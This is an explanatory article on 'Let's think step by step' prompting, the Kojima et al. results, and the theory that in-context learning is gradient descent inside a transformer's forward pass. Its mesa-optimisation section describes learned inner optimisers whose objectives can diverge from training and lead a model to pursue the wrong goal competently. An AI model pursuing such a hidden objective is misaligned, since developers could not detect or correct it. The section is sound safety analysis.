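# "Think step by step" prompting and the theory that in-context learning is optimisation

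## Prompts, in-context learning and gradient descent

Large language models are neural networks that continue text. The text a user supplies is the prompt, and its wording can affect how often a model answers correctly without changing anything stored in the model. In step-by-step prompting, a well-known case, the user adds a general sentence such as "Let's think step by step" to a question, and the model writes out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. A separate theory holds that models adapt to their prompts by running a learning algorithm on the examples in the prompt, much like the algorithm that trained them. That theory doesn't easily account for step-by-step prompting, which works without any examples.

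In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) asked OpenAI's GPT-3 how many blue golf balls a juggler has if half of the juggler's 16 balls are golf balls and half of the golf balls are blue. When the prompt ended with "The answer (arabic numerals) is", the model answered 8, which is the number of golf balls of any colour. When the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step." instead, the model wrote that half of the 16 balls makes 8 golf balls and that half of those makes 4 blue ones, which is correct. On a whole set of arithmetic problems, adding the same sentence raised a later GPT-3 model's accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7%.

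The added sentence, "Let's think step by step", contains nothing about jugglers, golf balls or halving. Kojima and colleagues used it unchanged on questions about dates, coin flips and the last letters of names. A solved example would at least show the model what a solution looks like, but this sentence gives no information about the task. What a model could learn from it depends on what happens between the prompt and the answer, and on what counts as learning.

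### How a model gets from a prompt to an answer

Before a model can process text, software cuts it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually stay whole, while rarer ones are split. The university textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Leiden is beautiful in summer.", which becomes seven tokens, with the city's name split in two and the full stop as its own token.

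Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. One such computation is a forward pass. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole text:

P(w₁, …, wₖ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Everything to the right of it is context, and writing a prompt amounts to choosing that context.

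Most large language models are transformers, a type of network built around an operation called attention. Inside a transformer each token is a vector (a list of numbers), and the vectors pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in the largest version of GPT-3. In each layer, attention brings information from earlier tokens into the current one. The network computes a "query" vector for the current token, and a "key" and a "value" vector for that token and every token before it. It scores each token by how well its key matches the query, using a dot product. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

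output = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₜvₜ

For example, if three tokens score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the first token's value contributes most to the result. Tokens later in the text get a weight of zero because a mask sets their scores to minus infinity.

"Weights" has two meanings here. The network computes its attention weights afresh for every text. Training sets the model's own weights, also called its parameters, and processing prompts does not change them. Much of the theory about learning from prompts starts from the attention sum, since researchers have shown that small transformers can use it to reproduce a step of a standard learning algorithm on simple regression problems.

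A forward pass yields only one new token. To get a longer reply, the program running the model adds that token to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the reply is complete, so generated text becomes input. Kojima and colleagues relied on this directly by calling the model twice for each question. In one example, Joe throws 25 punches a minute for five three-minute rounds, and the model has to find the total. On the first call, the model wrote out the steps, reaching 75 punches in a round and 375 in the fight. The researchers then joined the question, the phrase "Let's think step by step" and the model's steps into a new prompt, added "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and called the model again to obtain 375.

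This already makes the two juggler prompts differ more than they appear to. With the first, the model had to produce the number immediately, whereas with the second, it had written "8 golf balls" before it produced the 4, so attention could draw on those words. The phrase changes what the model writes, which in turn changes the input to every later forward pass.

Two stages of training come before prompting. Pretraining sets the weights by having the model predict the next token across a very large body of text, about 300 billion tokens for GPT-3. Instruction tuning then trains the model further to follow instructions rather than continue them as text, as a purely pretrained model would.

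### Prompts with and without examples

The usual names for prompts come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. A few-shot prompt contains solved examples of the task, called demonstrations, followed by a new case for the model to complete. For example, a prompt for translating "cheese" into French might first list a few English words with their French equivalents. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 demonstrations, as many as fit into the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could process at once. A one-shot prompt has one demonstration, and a zero-shot prompt has none, only a description of the task, such as "Translate English to French", or the question itself.

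Both of the juggler prompts were zero-shot. Kojima and colleagues also show the same problem preceded by a demonstration, a solved question about a man called Roger who buys tennis balls. When the demonstration gave only Roger's final total, the model again answered 8. When it included the steps to reach the total, the model wrote out its own steps and answered 4. This second method, few-shot chain-of-thought prompting, came before the zero-shot version. In this one illustration, the model answered correctly only when it wrote out steps, whether or not the prompt included a solved example.

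### Two senses of in-context learning

In-context learning means, roughly, that a model gets better at a task because of what is in its prompt, while its weights stay fixed. Researchers disagree about which prompts count, and the disagreement goes back to the paper that made the term popular. In that paper, Brown and colleagues first describe a model conditioned on "a natural language instruction and/or a few demonstrations", which includes zero-shot prompts. A page later they write of "few-shot learning, or in-context learning", as though the two were the same. Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024) compared these passages in *The Prompt Report*, a survey of prompting techniques, and concluded that Brown and colleagues' paper seems to contain two definitions.

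The narrow sense counts only learning from demonstrations. It is the usual choice in theoretical work, partly because it is easy to write down. In the formulation of *In-Context Learning as Nonparametric Conditional Probability Estimation* (2025), a prompt is a sequence

(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, x_N, y_N, x_N+1)

in which every y is the output of some unknown function f applied to the x before it, and the model has to predict the output for the last x. Papers on language models use the narrow sense as well. *When Context Sticks* (2026) defines in-context learning as learning a task from a few examples given as demonstrations, and Kojima and colleagues contrast their own method with the "few-shot (in-context) approach" of earlier work.

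In the wide sense, in-context learning includes any case where something in the prompt helps. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) uses the broadest definition, counting any case in which earlier context improves later predictions in a non-trivial way, even working out which noun a pronoun refers to. Few-shot learning is then a small part of in-context learning, which also includes following instructions and role-play. One of the paper's examples is a prompt that introduces the answer as the work of a masterful French translator, which beat simple few-shot prompts in earlier research. Another example, which falls between the two senses, is a prompt that lists practice problems without their solutions, which can still improve performance substantially. Lampinen and colleagues note that, for familiar kinds of problem, such a list may only cue skills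 the model already has.

*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) lists zero-shot prompting as a kind of in-context learning. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) also covers it under that heading, but adds that it involves no "learning" process in the traditional sense. According to *Nested Learning* (2025), the original definition of in-context learning was broad, but later work formalised it only for transformers trained to predict the next token, leaving the general form relatively unexplored.

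Two people can agree on every experimental result and still disagree about whether the step-by-step phrase counts against the theory, because the answer depends on which sense of in-context learning they use. When the phrase is used without examples, N is zero in the formal definition above, and the prompt contains an x but no y. In the narrow sense, a model that answers better after "Let's think step by step" is therefore not doing in-context learning, and a theory of in-context learning need not explain the improvement. In the wide sense, the phrase is an instruction like any other, and a theory that cannot account for it is at best incomplete.

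The word "learning" is also ambiguous. The model might learn something new from a prompt, or the prompt might only indicate which of the model's existing abilities to use. Brown and colleagues deliberately left this open, stating in a footnote that their terms cover both possibilities. Schulhoff and colleagues, who adopt the wide sense, call the word "learn" misleading because the skills may already have been in the training data.

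### Loss and gradient descent

In ordinary machine learning, training changes a model's weights to reduce the loss, which measures the model's error. When the model predicts a number, a common loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the correct value. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next.

Gradient descent is the standard way to bring the loss down. The gradient shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and the method moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss fastest:

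w_new = w − (learning rate) × (gradient of the loss)

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step. For example, a model with a single weight w might predict y by multiplying x by w, with x = 2, y = 6 as its only training example. If w starts at 1, the prediction is 2 and the squared error is 16. The gradient is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the new weight is 1 + 1.6 = 2.6. The prediction rises to 5.2 and the squared error falls to 0.64. A second step takes w to 2.92, and further steps bring it closer to 3, where the error is zero. Training a language model applies the same rule to billions of weights at once. After each forward pass, a backward pass computes the gradient for all of them.

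The optimisation account of in-context learning proposes that something like gradient descent also happens inside the forward pass. The model's stored weights stay fixed. On this view, the w that improves is a temporary quantity that the network computes across its layers. Brown and colleagues had already described training as an outer loop and in-context learning as an inner loop within the forward pass, but they did not commit to a particular algorithm for the inner loop, as the optimisation account does.

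The update in the worked example needed both an x and a y. Without the y value, 6, there would be no error from which to compute a gradient. A few-shot prompt supplies such pairs, but a zero-shot prompt supplies a question without an answer, and the step-by-step phrase doesn't add one. The gradient therefore can't be computed unless the error signal can come from something other than demonstrations.

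### Mesa-optimisation

A model that ran gradient descent inside its forward pass would be an example of mesa-optimisation, which AI safety researchers described in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper calls a system an optimiser if it searches internally through a space of possibilities for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches through possible weights for ones that give a low loss. Mesa-optimisation occurs when one optimiser, such as the training process, produces a model that is itself an optimiser. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta".) Programmers choose the training process's objective, called the base objective, but nobody directly specifies the model's own mesa-objective, which training selects only because it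 led to good performance.

The two objectives can agree throughout training and diverge afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system trained to reach the doors in a set of mazes where every door happens to be red. The system might end up seeking doors or seeking red things, and either goal would lead it to the doors in the training mazes.

Safety researchers care about this because a model could be running a powerful search that its developers did not intend and do not know about. If that search had a different objective from the one used in training, the model could competently pursue the wrong goal in situations that training did not cover.

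Researchers have looked for mesa-optimisation in in-context learning, among other places. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) judged in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* that controlled experiments show transformers can mesa-optimise in principle, but they considered it unclear whether models trained on ordinary language do. Even if such models do, this would be some way from the scenario that worries people most. Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 definition of an optimiser includes an inner process that only reduces prediction error on a handful of examples in a prompt. However, the objective of such a process concerns those examples, and Hubinger and colleagues were chiefly concerned about objectives that extend to the real world.

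Their definition also limits what accuracy scores can show, because it refers to the algorithm a system runs internally and explicitly not to how the system behaves. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle without optimising anything. Similarly, a model that improves when it gets more examples need not be running gradient descent on them, since other procedures could produce the same improvement.

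## A single sentence that raises accuracy: 2021 to 2022

In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) argued that the examples in a prompt often only indicate which of GPT-3's existing abilities to use, and that a well-chosen description can do the same. They called this "task location". It is a simpler explanation of why examples help than the one researchers proposed a year later, that models run gradient descent on their prompts.

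They tested translation from French to English. A few pairs of sentences contain far too little French to learn from, so a model that translates well must rely on what it learned in pretraining. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference version. With ten translated sentences in the prompt, laid out as in the original GPT-3 experiments, a GPT-3 model with about 13 billion parameters scored 27.9. With no examples, and only the labels "French:" before the sentence and "English:" after it, the same model scored 33.3. Adding one example to this simpler layout lowered the score to 27.6, because the model tended to treat the example as part of a continuing story. Ten examples in the same layout raised it to 33.4.

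The result came from a single task, which favoured their argument because no short prompt could have taught the skill. It was also less clear for a smaller model, which scored 25.1 with ten examples in the original layout and 23.5 with the two labels alone. Reynolds and McDonell noticed that when GPT-3 failed without examples, it often didn't attempt a translation at all, and instead wrote another French sentence or a row of underscores. They predicted that prompts with and without examples would score about the same if such failures were left out, but they did not test this.

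They extended the idea to reasoning. If a prompt forces GPT-3 to answer in the next token, all the computation has to fit into one forward pass, with no written intermediate steps. They argued that GPT-3 had already learned many procedures for working through problems, so a short cue might be enough to start one. One cue was "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps". When they added it to a question about the value of f(f(3)), where f(x) = x × x, GPT-3 wrote out steps but answered 27 instead of 81. When they added it to an analogy question from the SAT, a US college admissions test, GPT-3 set out a sensible four-step procedure. They reported no scores for the cue.

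Both ideas had precedents. Reynolds and McDonell credited GPT-3 users who had posted experiments on blogs and Twitter in which they led the model through mathematics problems in dialogue. Meanwhile, other researchers were getting models to write out their working in different ways.

### Training on worked steps, then showing them

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, trained models to write intermediate results into what they called a scratchpad. For the sum 29 + 57, the training text adds 9 and 7, records a 6 and a carried 1, then adds 2, 5 and the carried 1 to get 8, and ends with 86. The researchers trained models on sums of up to eight digits and tested them on sums of nine and ten digits. Models trained only on sums and answers failed completely on the longer sums, while those trained with the scratchpad solved some, and larger models solved more.

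Scratchpads also worked without further training. When Nye and colleagues put four worked examples in the prompt of a model with 137 billion parameters, its accuracy at evaluating polynomials rose from 8.8% to 20.1%. But when they trained models on only 374 programming problems to predict the output of Python programs, the model with a scratchpad got 5% right, compared with 10% for the model that answered directly. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, a survey from 2026, still distinguishes scratchpads from chains of thought, on the grounds that a scratchpad explicitly stores results for later steps to reuse.

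In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) did without the training and relied on worked examples in the prompt. They wrote eight arithmetic questions with short solutions and used the same eight for nearly all their arithmetic tests, including GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, solved 17.9% of the GSM8K problems after plain examples and 56.9% after examples with reasoning, according to figures that Kojima and colleagues later quoted.

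The gains appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than with plain examples. The change was very small or negative on single-step problems. Wei and colleagues also tried replacing the reasoning with a row of dots and moving it after the answer. Both versions performed about as well as plain examples, so the benefit depended on writing out the reasoning before the answer.

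Wei and colleagues reported results only for prompts that contained examples, so it was natural to see the method as few-shot learning, in which the model learns a way of reasoning from those examples.

### One problem, two prompts

Kojima and colleagues replaced the demonstrations with one general sentence. In one of their problems, Megan gets 11 pieces of candy from neighbours and 5 from her sister, and eats 8 a day. The model has to work out how long the candy will last. When the prompt ended with "The answer (arabic numerals) is", the model answered 3 days.

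With the step-by-step phrase, the model wrote on the first call that Megan had 16 pieces in total, enough for 8 on the first day and 8 on the second. On the second call, it gave the correct answer, 2.

If M stands for the model, x for the question, t for the step-by-step phrase and a for the words that ask for the answer, the two calls are

z = M(x, t)

y = M(x, t, z, a)

where z is the reasoning and y the answer. The only new material about the problem is z, and the model wrote that itself.

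A program then took the first number in y as the answer or, for multiple-choice questions, the first capital letter. Kojima and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, so a prompt without examples gives the same result each time. They limited most models to 128 tokens of output, which sometimes cut off the reasoning before it reached an answer.

### Results on twelve datasets

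The researchers tested 17 models with 0.3 billion to 540 billion parameters, though not every model on every dataset. Most of the results come from text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 and the best model then available to outside researchers. The scores show how GPT-3 and its contemporaries responded to prompts, but models have changed so much since 2022 that the results provide little evidence about current systems.

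| Dataset | Kind of question | Without the phrase | With the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | Arithmetic in several steps | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| GSM8K | School word problems | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| AQUA-RAT | Multiple-choice algebra | 22.4% | 33.5% |
| SVAMP | Varied arithmetic word problems | 58.8% | 62.1% |
| SingleEq | Easier arithmetic | 74.6% | 78.0% |
| AddSub | Addition and subtraction | 72.2% | 69.6% |
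| Last letters | Joining the last letters of four names | 0.2% | 57.6% |
| Coin flip | Tracking a coin that people may turn over | 12.8% | 91.4% |
| Date understanding | Working out a date | 49.3% | 67.5% |
| Shuffled objects | Tracking swaps between three people | 31.3% | 52.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 68.8% | 64.6% |
| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no questions with hidden steps | 12.7% | 54.8% |

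MultiArith has 600 problems, so the model went from about 106 correct answers to 472. The last-letters test has 500, and the model went from one correct answer to 288. In a typical item, the model has to turn "Vinny Landon Miguel Caitlyn" into "ynln". With the phrase, it wrote the last letter of each name and then joined them.

The wording of the request for an answer inflated two of the largest gains. Coin flip and StrategyQA both ask for a yes or a no, so guessing should get about half the answers right, yet the scores without the step-by-step phrase were below 13%. Kojima and colleagues reran the experiment, replacing "The answer (Yes or No) is" with "The answer is". Without the step-by-step phrase, the coin-flip score rose from 12.8% to 53.8%, and the StrategyQA score from 12.7% to 54.3%. Adding the phrase still raised coin-flip accuracy to 87.8%, but it lowered StrategyQA accuracy slightly,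 to 52.3%, so the apparent gain on StrategyQA came from the original wording. The arithmetic gains hold up much better. With the plainer request, the step-by-step phrase raised accuracy from 22.7% to 79.3% on MultiArith and from 12.5% to 40.5% on GSM8K.

PaLM showed gains of a similar size, from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith and from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K. On GSM8K, PaLM solved 35.3% of the problems only with the phrase, but the phrase also made it fail on another 4.8% that it solved without the phrase, sometimes by causing it to output only blank lines. It solved 7.7% both with and without the phrase and failed both times on the rest, about half of the problems.

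### The phrase compared with examples

For a theory in which models learn from demonstrations, the most telling comparison is between the phrase and prompts that contain demonstrations. On MultiArith, eight examples without reasoning raised text-davinci-002's accuracy from 17.7% to 33.8%, and two raised it to 33.7%. The phrase with no examples reached 78.7%, and eight examples with reasoning reached 93.0%. The order was the same on GSM8K, where eight examples without reasoning gave 15.6%, the phrase 40.7%, and eight examples with reasoning 48.7%.

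Plain examples are at a disadvantage here, however, because each one shows a question followed immediately by a number, which sets a pattern of answering without any working. With eight such examples in the prompt, the model again answered that Megan's candy would last 3 days. Comparing the phrase with examples that include reasoning is more informative. Adding eight of these to a prompt with no help raised accuracy by 75 points on MultiArith and 38 on GSM8K, and the phrase alone achieved about four-fifths of each gain. Adding the phrase to these examples changed little (92.8% on MultiArith and 51.5% on GSM8K).

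That proportion depends heavily on the model. In the original GPT-3, which had no instruction tuning, the phrase raised MultiArith accuracy from 3.3% to 19.0%, while eight examples with reasoning raised it to 44.3%. In text-davinci-001, an earlier instruction-tuned model, accuracy was higher with the phrase (47.8%) than with the examples (36.8%). The phrase had some effect after pretraining alone, but a much larger one in models that were also instruction-tuned. OpenAI had published little about what these models were trained on, which Kojima and colleagues listed as a limitation. They argued that gains across so many models and tasks made simple memorisation unlikely. But the results can't show how much step-by-step reasoning the training data contained, or how often a phrase like this one introduced it.

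### Where the phrase did not help

On CommonsenseQA, the phrase lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%. One question asks where a well-used toy car is likely to be, and the expected answer is a child's room. Without the phrase, the model chose that option. With it, the model wrote that a toy car would be in a child's room and that a child's room would be in a house, and concluded that the answer was "house". In other cases, it gave reasons for several options and did not choose between them.

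Kojima and colleagues also read a sample of the model's reasoning. Of 50 correct answers to the everyday questions in CommonsenseQA, 22% followed reasoning that was wrong or did not narrow the options down to one. On the arithmetic problems in MultiArith, the figure was 6%.

The phrase made little difference to the easier arithmetic sets either. On SingleEq, accuracy rose by 3.4 points with one answer prompt and did not change with the plainer one. On AddSub, it fell with both. These problems need few steps, and the extra writing gave the model more chances to go wrong. In one AddSub problem, Melanie buys three video games and already owns four others. The model correctly added the three prices to get $22.58, then subtracted 4 because of the games she already had. It made the same kind of mistake on MultiArith, where it sometimes reached the right number and kept calculating until it had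 a wrong one.

Small models gained little or nothing from the phrase. The three smaller versions of the original GPT-3, with up to 6.7 billion parameters, scored between 1.3% and 2.0% on MultiArith without it and between 1.7% and 2.3% with it. GPT-2, GPT-J and OPT, three openly available models with between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters, scored slightly lower with the phrase. Among the PaLM models on GSM8K, the phrase added 0.3 points at 8 billion parameters, 3.5 points at 62 billion and 30.5 points at 540 billion.

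The small models' output makes the reason fairly plain. Given a problem about packing cupcakes, GPT-J wrote "Step 1:" through "Step 25:" with nothing after any of them. GPT-2 repeated one sentence about a boy eating cupcakes until it ran out of space. GPT-J had evidently learned the format of a list of steps but couldn't produce useful ones. This fits the task-location account, since a cue can only bring out an ability the model has, but larger models are also better at following instructions and learning from examples, so other explanations remain possible.

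### Sixteen phrases

Kojima and colleagues tried 16 phrases on MultiArith with text-davinci-002 to test whether the wording mattered or any extra text before the answer would help. They classed nine phrases as instructive, because these encourage reasoning, and four as misleading, because these discourage reasoning or point it in the wrong direction. The other three were irrelevant.

| Phrase | Kind | Accuracy |
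|---|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | Instructive | 78.7% |
| First, | Instructive | 77.3% |
| Let's think about this logically. | Instructive | 74.5% |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | Instructive | 72.2% |
| Let's be realistic and think step by step. | Instructive | 70.8% |
| Let's think like a detective step by step. | Instructive | 70.3% |
| Let's think | Instructive | 57.5% |
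| Before we dive into the answer, | Instructive | 55.7% |
| The answer is after the proof. | Instructive | 45.7% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | Misleading | 18.8% |
| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | Misleading | 18.7% |
| Let's count the number of "a" in the question. | Misleading | 16.7% |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | Misleading | 9.3% |
| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | Irrelevant | 17.5% |
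| Abrakadabra! | Irrelevant | 15.5% |
| It's a beautiful day. | Irrelevant | 13.1% |
| (no phrase) | | 17.7% |

Every instructive phrase raised accuracy by at least 28 points over the score without a phrase, while none of the others raised it by more than about one point, so extra words alone did not produce the gain. The cue that Reynolds and McDonell had proposed without reporting scores came fourth, at 72.2%.

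Within the instructive group, accuracy is only loosely related to what the phrase means. The single word "First," had the second-highest accuracy. It doesn't mention thinking, but it makes a sequence of steps a likely continuation, and on the candy problem the model continued by adding up the pieces. "Let's think" does mention thinking, but scored 20 points lower. On the candy problem, the model continued with "about this in terms of days" and answered that the candy would last 16 days. A phrase may work more as the opening of a certain kind of text than as a request.

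The low scores have different causes. When told to reason step by step and reach an incorrect answer, the model roughly did so, writing out steps for the candy problem and ending with 4 days. Its 18.7% score is therefore low at least partly because it followed the instruction. After the irrelevant phrases, it usually gave an answer with no working, and some of these answers counted as correct by luck. After "Abrakadabra!", for example, the model wrote that the candy would last 2.75 days, then gave the correct final answer of 2.

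The comparison covers one dataset and one model, and the researchers tested the misleading and irrelevant phrases about three months after the others. In the sample outputs, phrases that raised accuracy generally led the model to write out its working, so we can't tell from the scores whether those phrases do anything else. Later experiments examined that question.

### Examples from the wrong task

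Kojima and colleagues also tested what happens when demonstrations contain reasoning about something else. They took worked examples from CommonsenseQA, such as one about where to find a crowd of people, and placed them before MultiArith problems. Accuracy was 27.0%, compared with 17.7% for no help, 78.7% for the phrase and 88.2% for matching examples. (Their main comparison gives 93.0% for matching examples, and they do not explain the difference.)

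The output again suggests why. In one problem, a group earns a point for every 4 pounds of paper it recycles, and it recycles 14 pounds and then 2 more, so the answer is 4 points. After the commonsense examples, the model answered 3 points in a single sentence, without any calculation. The reasoning in those examples was a short remark about what the answer must be like, followed by a choice among the options, and that pattern does not suit arithmetic.

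The same examples did much better on AQUA-RAT, whose questions are mathematical but, like those in CommonsenseQA, multiple-choice. Accuracy was 31.9% with these examples, compared with 22.4% with no help, 33.5% with the phrase and 39.0% with matching examples. Kojima and colleagues concluded that models use demonstrations mostly to infer a repeated format, and less to infer the task. Two datasets are too few to support a general claim well, but the result does mean that demonstrations can help through their form even when their content is about something else. It also shows an advantage of the phrase, which left the model free to choose steps that suited the problem.

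### Searches for a better phrase

People had written all 16 of these phrases by hand. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, had a language model write candidates instead. They first collected reasoning that text-davinci-002 had produced after "Let's think step by step" and threw away everything that led to a wrong answer. They then searched for a phrase p, beginning with "Let's", that made the remaining reasoning as probable as possible:

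best p = the phrase with the highest average of log P(reasoning | question, p)

The winning phrase began with "Let's work this out in a step by step way" and ended with a few words about making sure that the answer is correct. On MultiArith it scored 82.0%, compared with 78.7% for the original phrase, and on GSM8K it scored 43.0%, compared with 40.7%. It improved on the original phrase in six of the 12 datasets. The search was biased towards small changes because it rewarded phrases for reproducing reasoning that the original phrase had already produced.

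Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, used accuracy to guide their search instead. At each of up to 200 steps, they showed a language model the 20 best phrases so far with their scores, along with three sample problems, and asked it for phrases that would score higher. They then tested eight new candidates on a small sample of GSM8K training problems and added the results to the list. One search began with "Let's solve the problem", which scored about 60% on the sample. By the sixth step it had found "Let's do the math!", which scored 78.2%.

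These are the scores of several phrases on the full GSM8K test, using PaLM 2-L, a Google model without instruction tuning:

| Phrase | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step. | 80.2% |
| Break this down. | 79.9% |
| Let's think step by step. | 71.8% |
| Let's solve the problem together. | 60.5% |
| The phrase that Zhou and colleagues found | 58.8% |
| Let's work together to solve this problem step by step. | 49.4% |
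| (no phrase) | 34.0% |

"Let's think step by step" was therefore not the best phrase for every model, and the best phrases need not mention steps. Small changes in wording also had large effects. "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step" combines the meanings of two other phrases in the table but scored at least 11 points lower than either.

Both searches are optimisation in the ordinary sense, but they take place outside the forward pass. Researchers kept or discarded phrases based on how well they worked on problems with known answers. A phrase found this way may therefore carry some information from solved examples, even though the final prompt shows none. This matters when searched phrases are used as evidence about prompts without examples, but less so for "Let's think step by step", which people wrote without an automated search and which works across very different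 tasks.

Yang and colleagues repeated the GSM8K experiment with text-bison, another Google model, which did have instruction tuning. It scored 56.8% with no phrase, 64.4% with "Let's think step by step", and 65.6% with the phrase from Zhou and colleagues, which had scored much lower than "Let's think step by step" on PaLM 2-L. The best phrase from the new search reached 68.5%. Compared with no phrase, the best phrase raised accuracy by 46 points in PaLM 2-L and 12 points in text-bison.

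## Small transformers that carry out gradient descent: 2022 to 2023

While Kojima and colleagues were testing phrases that worked without examples, other researchers wanted to know how a network with fixed weights could learn from examples. They used small transformers and prompts that contained only numbers, because nobody can say exactly which algorithm solves a word problem or how much of the solution a model already knew. For numerical prompts, statisticians have several well-understood algorithms and can calculate the exact output of each.

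### Regression problems as prompts

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) introduced the experiment that much of the later work copied. Each prompt has the usual x and y pairs, followed by one x without a y, here called the query or x_query. Within a prompt, every y comes from the same hidden linear function, y = w · x, where x and w are lists of 20 numbers. The researchers drew a new w and new inputs at random for each prompt, so the network can't store the answer in its weights and has to work out from the pairs how x and y are related.

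Garg and colleagues trained a GPT-2-type transformer, with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, to predict every y in the list from what came before it. They trained it from scratch, without any text, for 500,000 steps. Each step used 64 new prompts, each with a different function, for a total of 32 million functions. Learning from examples was the network's only task, whereas GPT-3 developed that ability as a by-product of predicting text.

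The researchers measured error on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. They compared the transformer with least squares, the standard method of choosing the w with the smallest total squared error on the pairs. With 20 pairs, just enough to determine 20 unknown numbers, least squares makes no error and the transformer's error was 0.02. With 40 pairs, the transformer's error was 0.0006. Memorising the training functions can't explain this, because even the closest of the 32 million would have given an error of about 0.2. The transformer also did about as well when trained on only 10,000 functions.

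The network had learned a fairly general method. When all the example inputs came from one region of the space and the query from another, the error after 40 pairs was only 0.004, so the network was not just copying the nearest example. When the query pointed in a direction that the examples contained no information about, its output was close to zero, the best guess available. But when the researchers tripled the size of the inputs, the error rose to 0.58.

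Garg and colleagues trained other transformers on harder functions. One learned small neural networks from 100 pairs with an error of 0.17, the same as a neural network trained on those pairs with a variant of gradient descent. Another learned decision trees with an error of 0.12, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a popular tree-learning program. These scores showed that a transformer can learn from a prompt as well as standard algorithms do, or better, but they didn't show which algorithm it was using.

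### One layer of attention as one step of gradient descent

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, which first appeared in December 2022, proposed an answer. They simplified the transformer in two ways. They put each x and its y into a single token, and they left out the softmax, so that the attention scores serve directly as weights. This version is known as linear attention.

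Suppose a model with one weight w predicts y as wx. Its loss on N pairs is

L(w) = (1/2N) × [(wx₁ − y₁)² + … + (wx_N − y_N)²]

The factor of one half cancels the 2 that comes from differentiating a square, so the gradient is

(1/N) × [(wx₁ − y₁)x₁ + … + (wx_N − y_N)x_N]

If w starts at 0, the terms containing w vanish. One step with learning rate η then gives

w_new = (η/N) × (x₁y₁ + … + x_Ny_N)

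To predict the output for the query, the model multiplies this weight by x_query:

prediction = (η/N) × [y₁(x₁ × x_query) + … + y_N(x_N × x_query)]

The last line is an attention sum. The key for each example is its x, the value is its y, and the query is x_query. The score is the product of key and query, and the constant η/N can go into the layer's output weights. The match is exact, and it also holds when the inputs are lists of numbers, with dot products replacing ordinary products.

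Take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), which fit y = 2x, with a learning rate of 0.1. At w = 0 the two predictions are both 0, so they are too low by 2 and by 4. The gradient is ½ × (−2 × 1 − 4 × 2) = −5, the new weight is 0.5, and the prediction at x = 3 is 1.5. The attention layer computes

0.05 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 0.05 × (6 + 24) = 1.5

Gradient descent first works out a weight and then applies it to the query. The attention layer compares the query with each example and adds up the results, so the number 0.5 doesn't appear in its calculation. The learner with the weight w is implicit, in that the layer behaves as if there were one.

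The correct answer is 6, so one step at this learning rate leaves the prediction far off. A rate of 0.4 would have taken w to 2 in one step. In the transformer, the learning rate is part of the layer's trained weights, so training can find the rate that works best on average across prompts.

Additional layers can take further steps of gradient descent. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the layer also updates the examples by subtracting from each y the part that the new weight accounts for. In the example, the outputs 2 and 4 become 1.5 and 3. A second layer applies the same sum to these remainders and adds 0.05 × (1.5 × 3 + 3 × 6) = 1.125 to the prediction, bringing it to 2.625. A second step of ordinary gradient descent gives the same prediction, since it moves w from 0.5 to 0.875, and 0.875 × 3 = 2.625.

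Ordinary prompts don't supply x and y in one token, but von Oswald and colleagues proved that an earlier attention layer can copy them into one. They then trained a two-layer network on prompts in which x and y alternated, and it reached the loss of one gradient step, not two. Just before it reached that loss, the output of its first layer became sensitive to the neighbouring token, as it would if that layer had started to copy. Training took about ten times as long as before and succeeded only when the first layer had a softmax.

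### Whether training finds this solution

The derivation shows that suitable weights exist, but training might find different ones. To check, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on random regression problems, each with ten input-output pairs and ten numbers per input. They compared it with a layer whose weights they set by hand to perform one gradient step at the best learning rate they could find.

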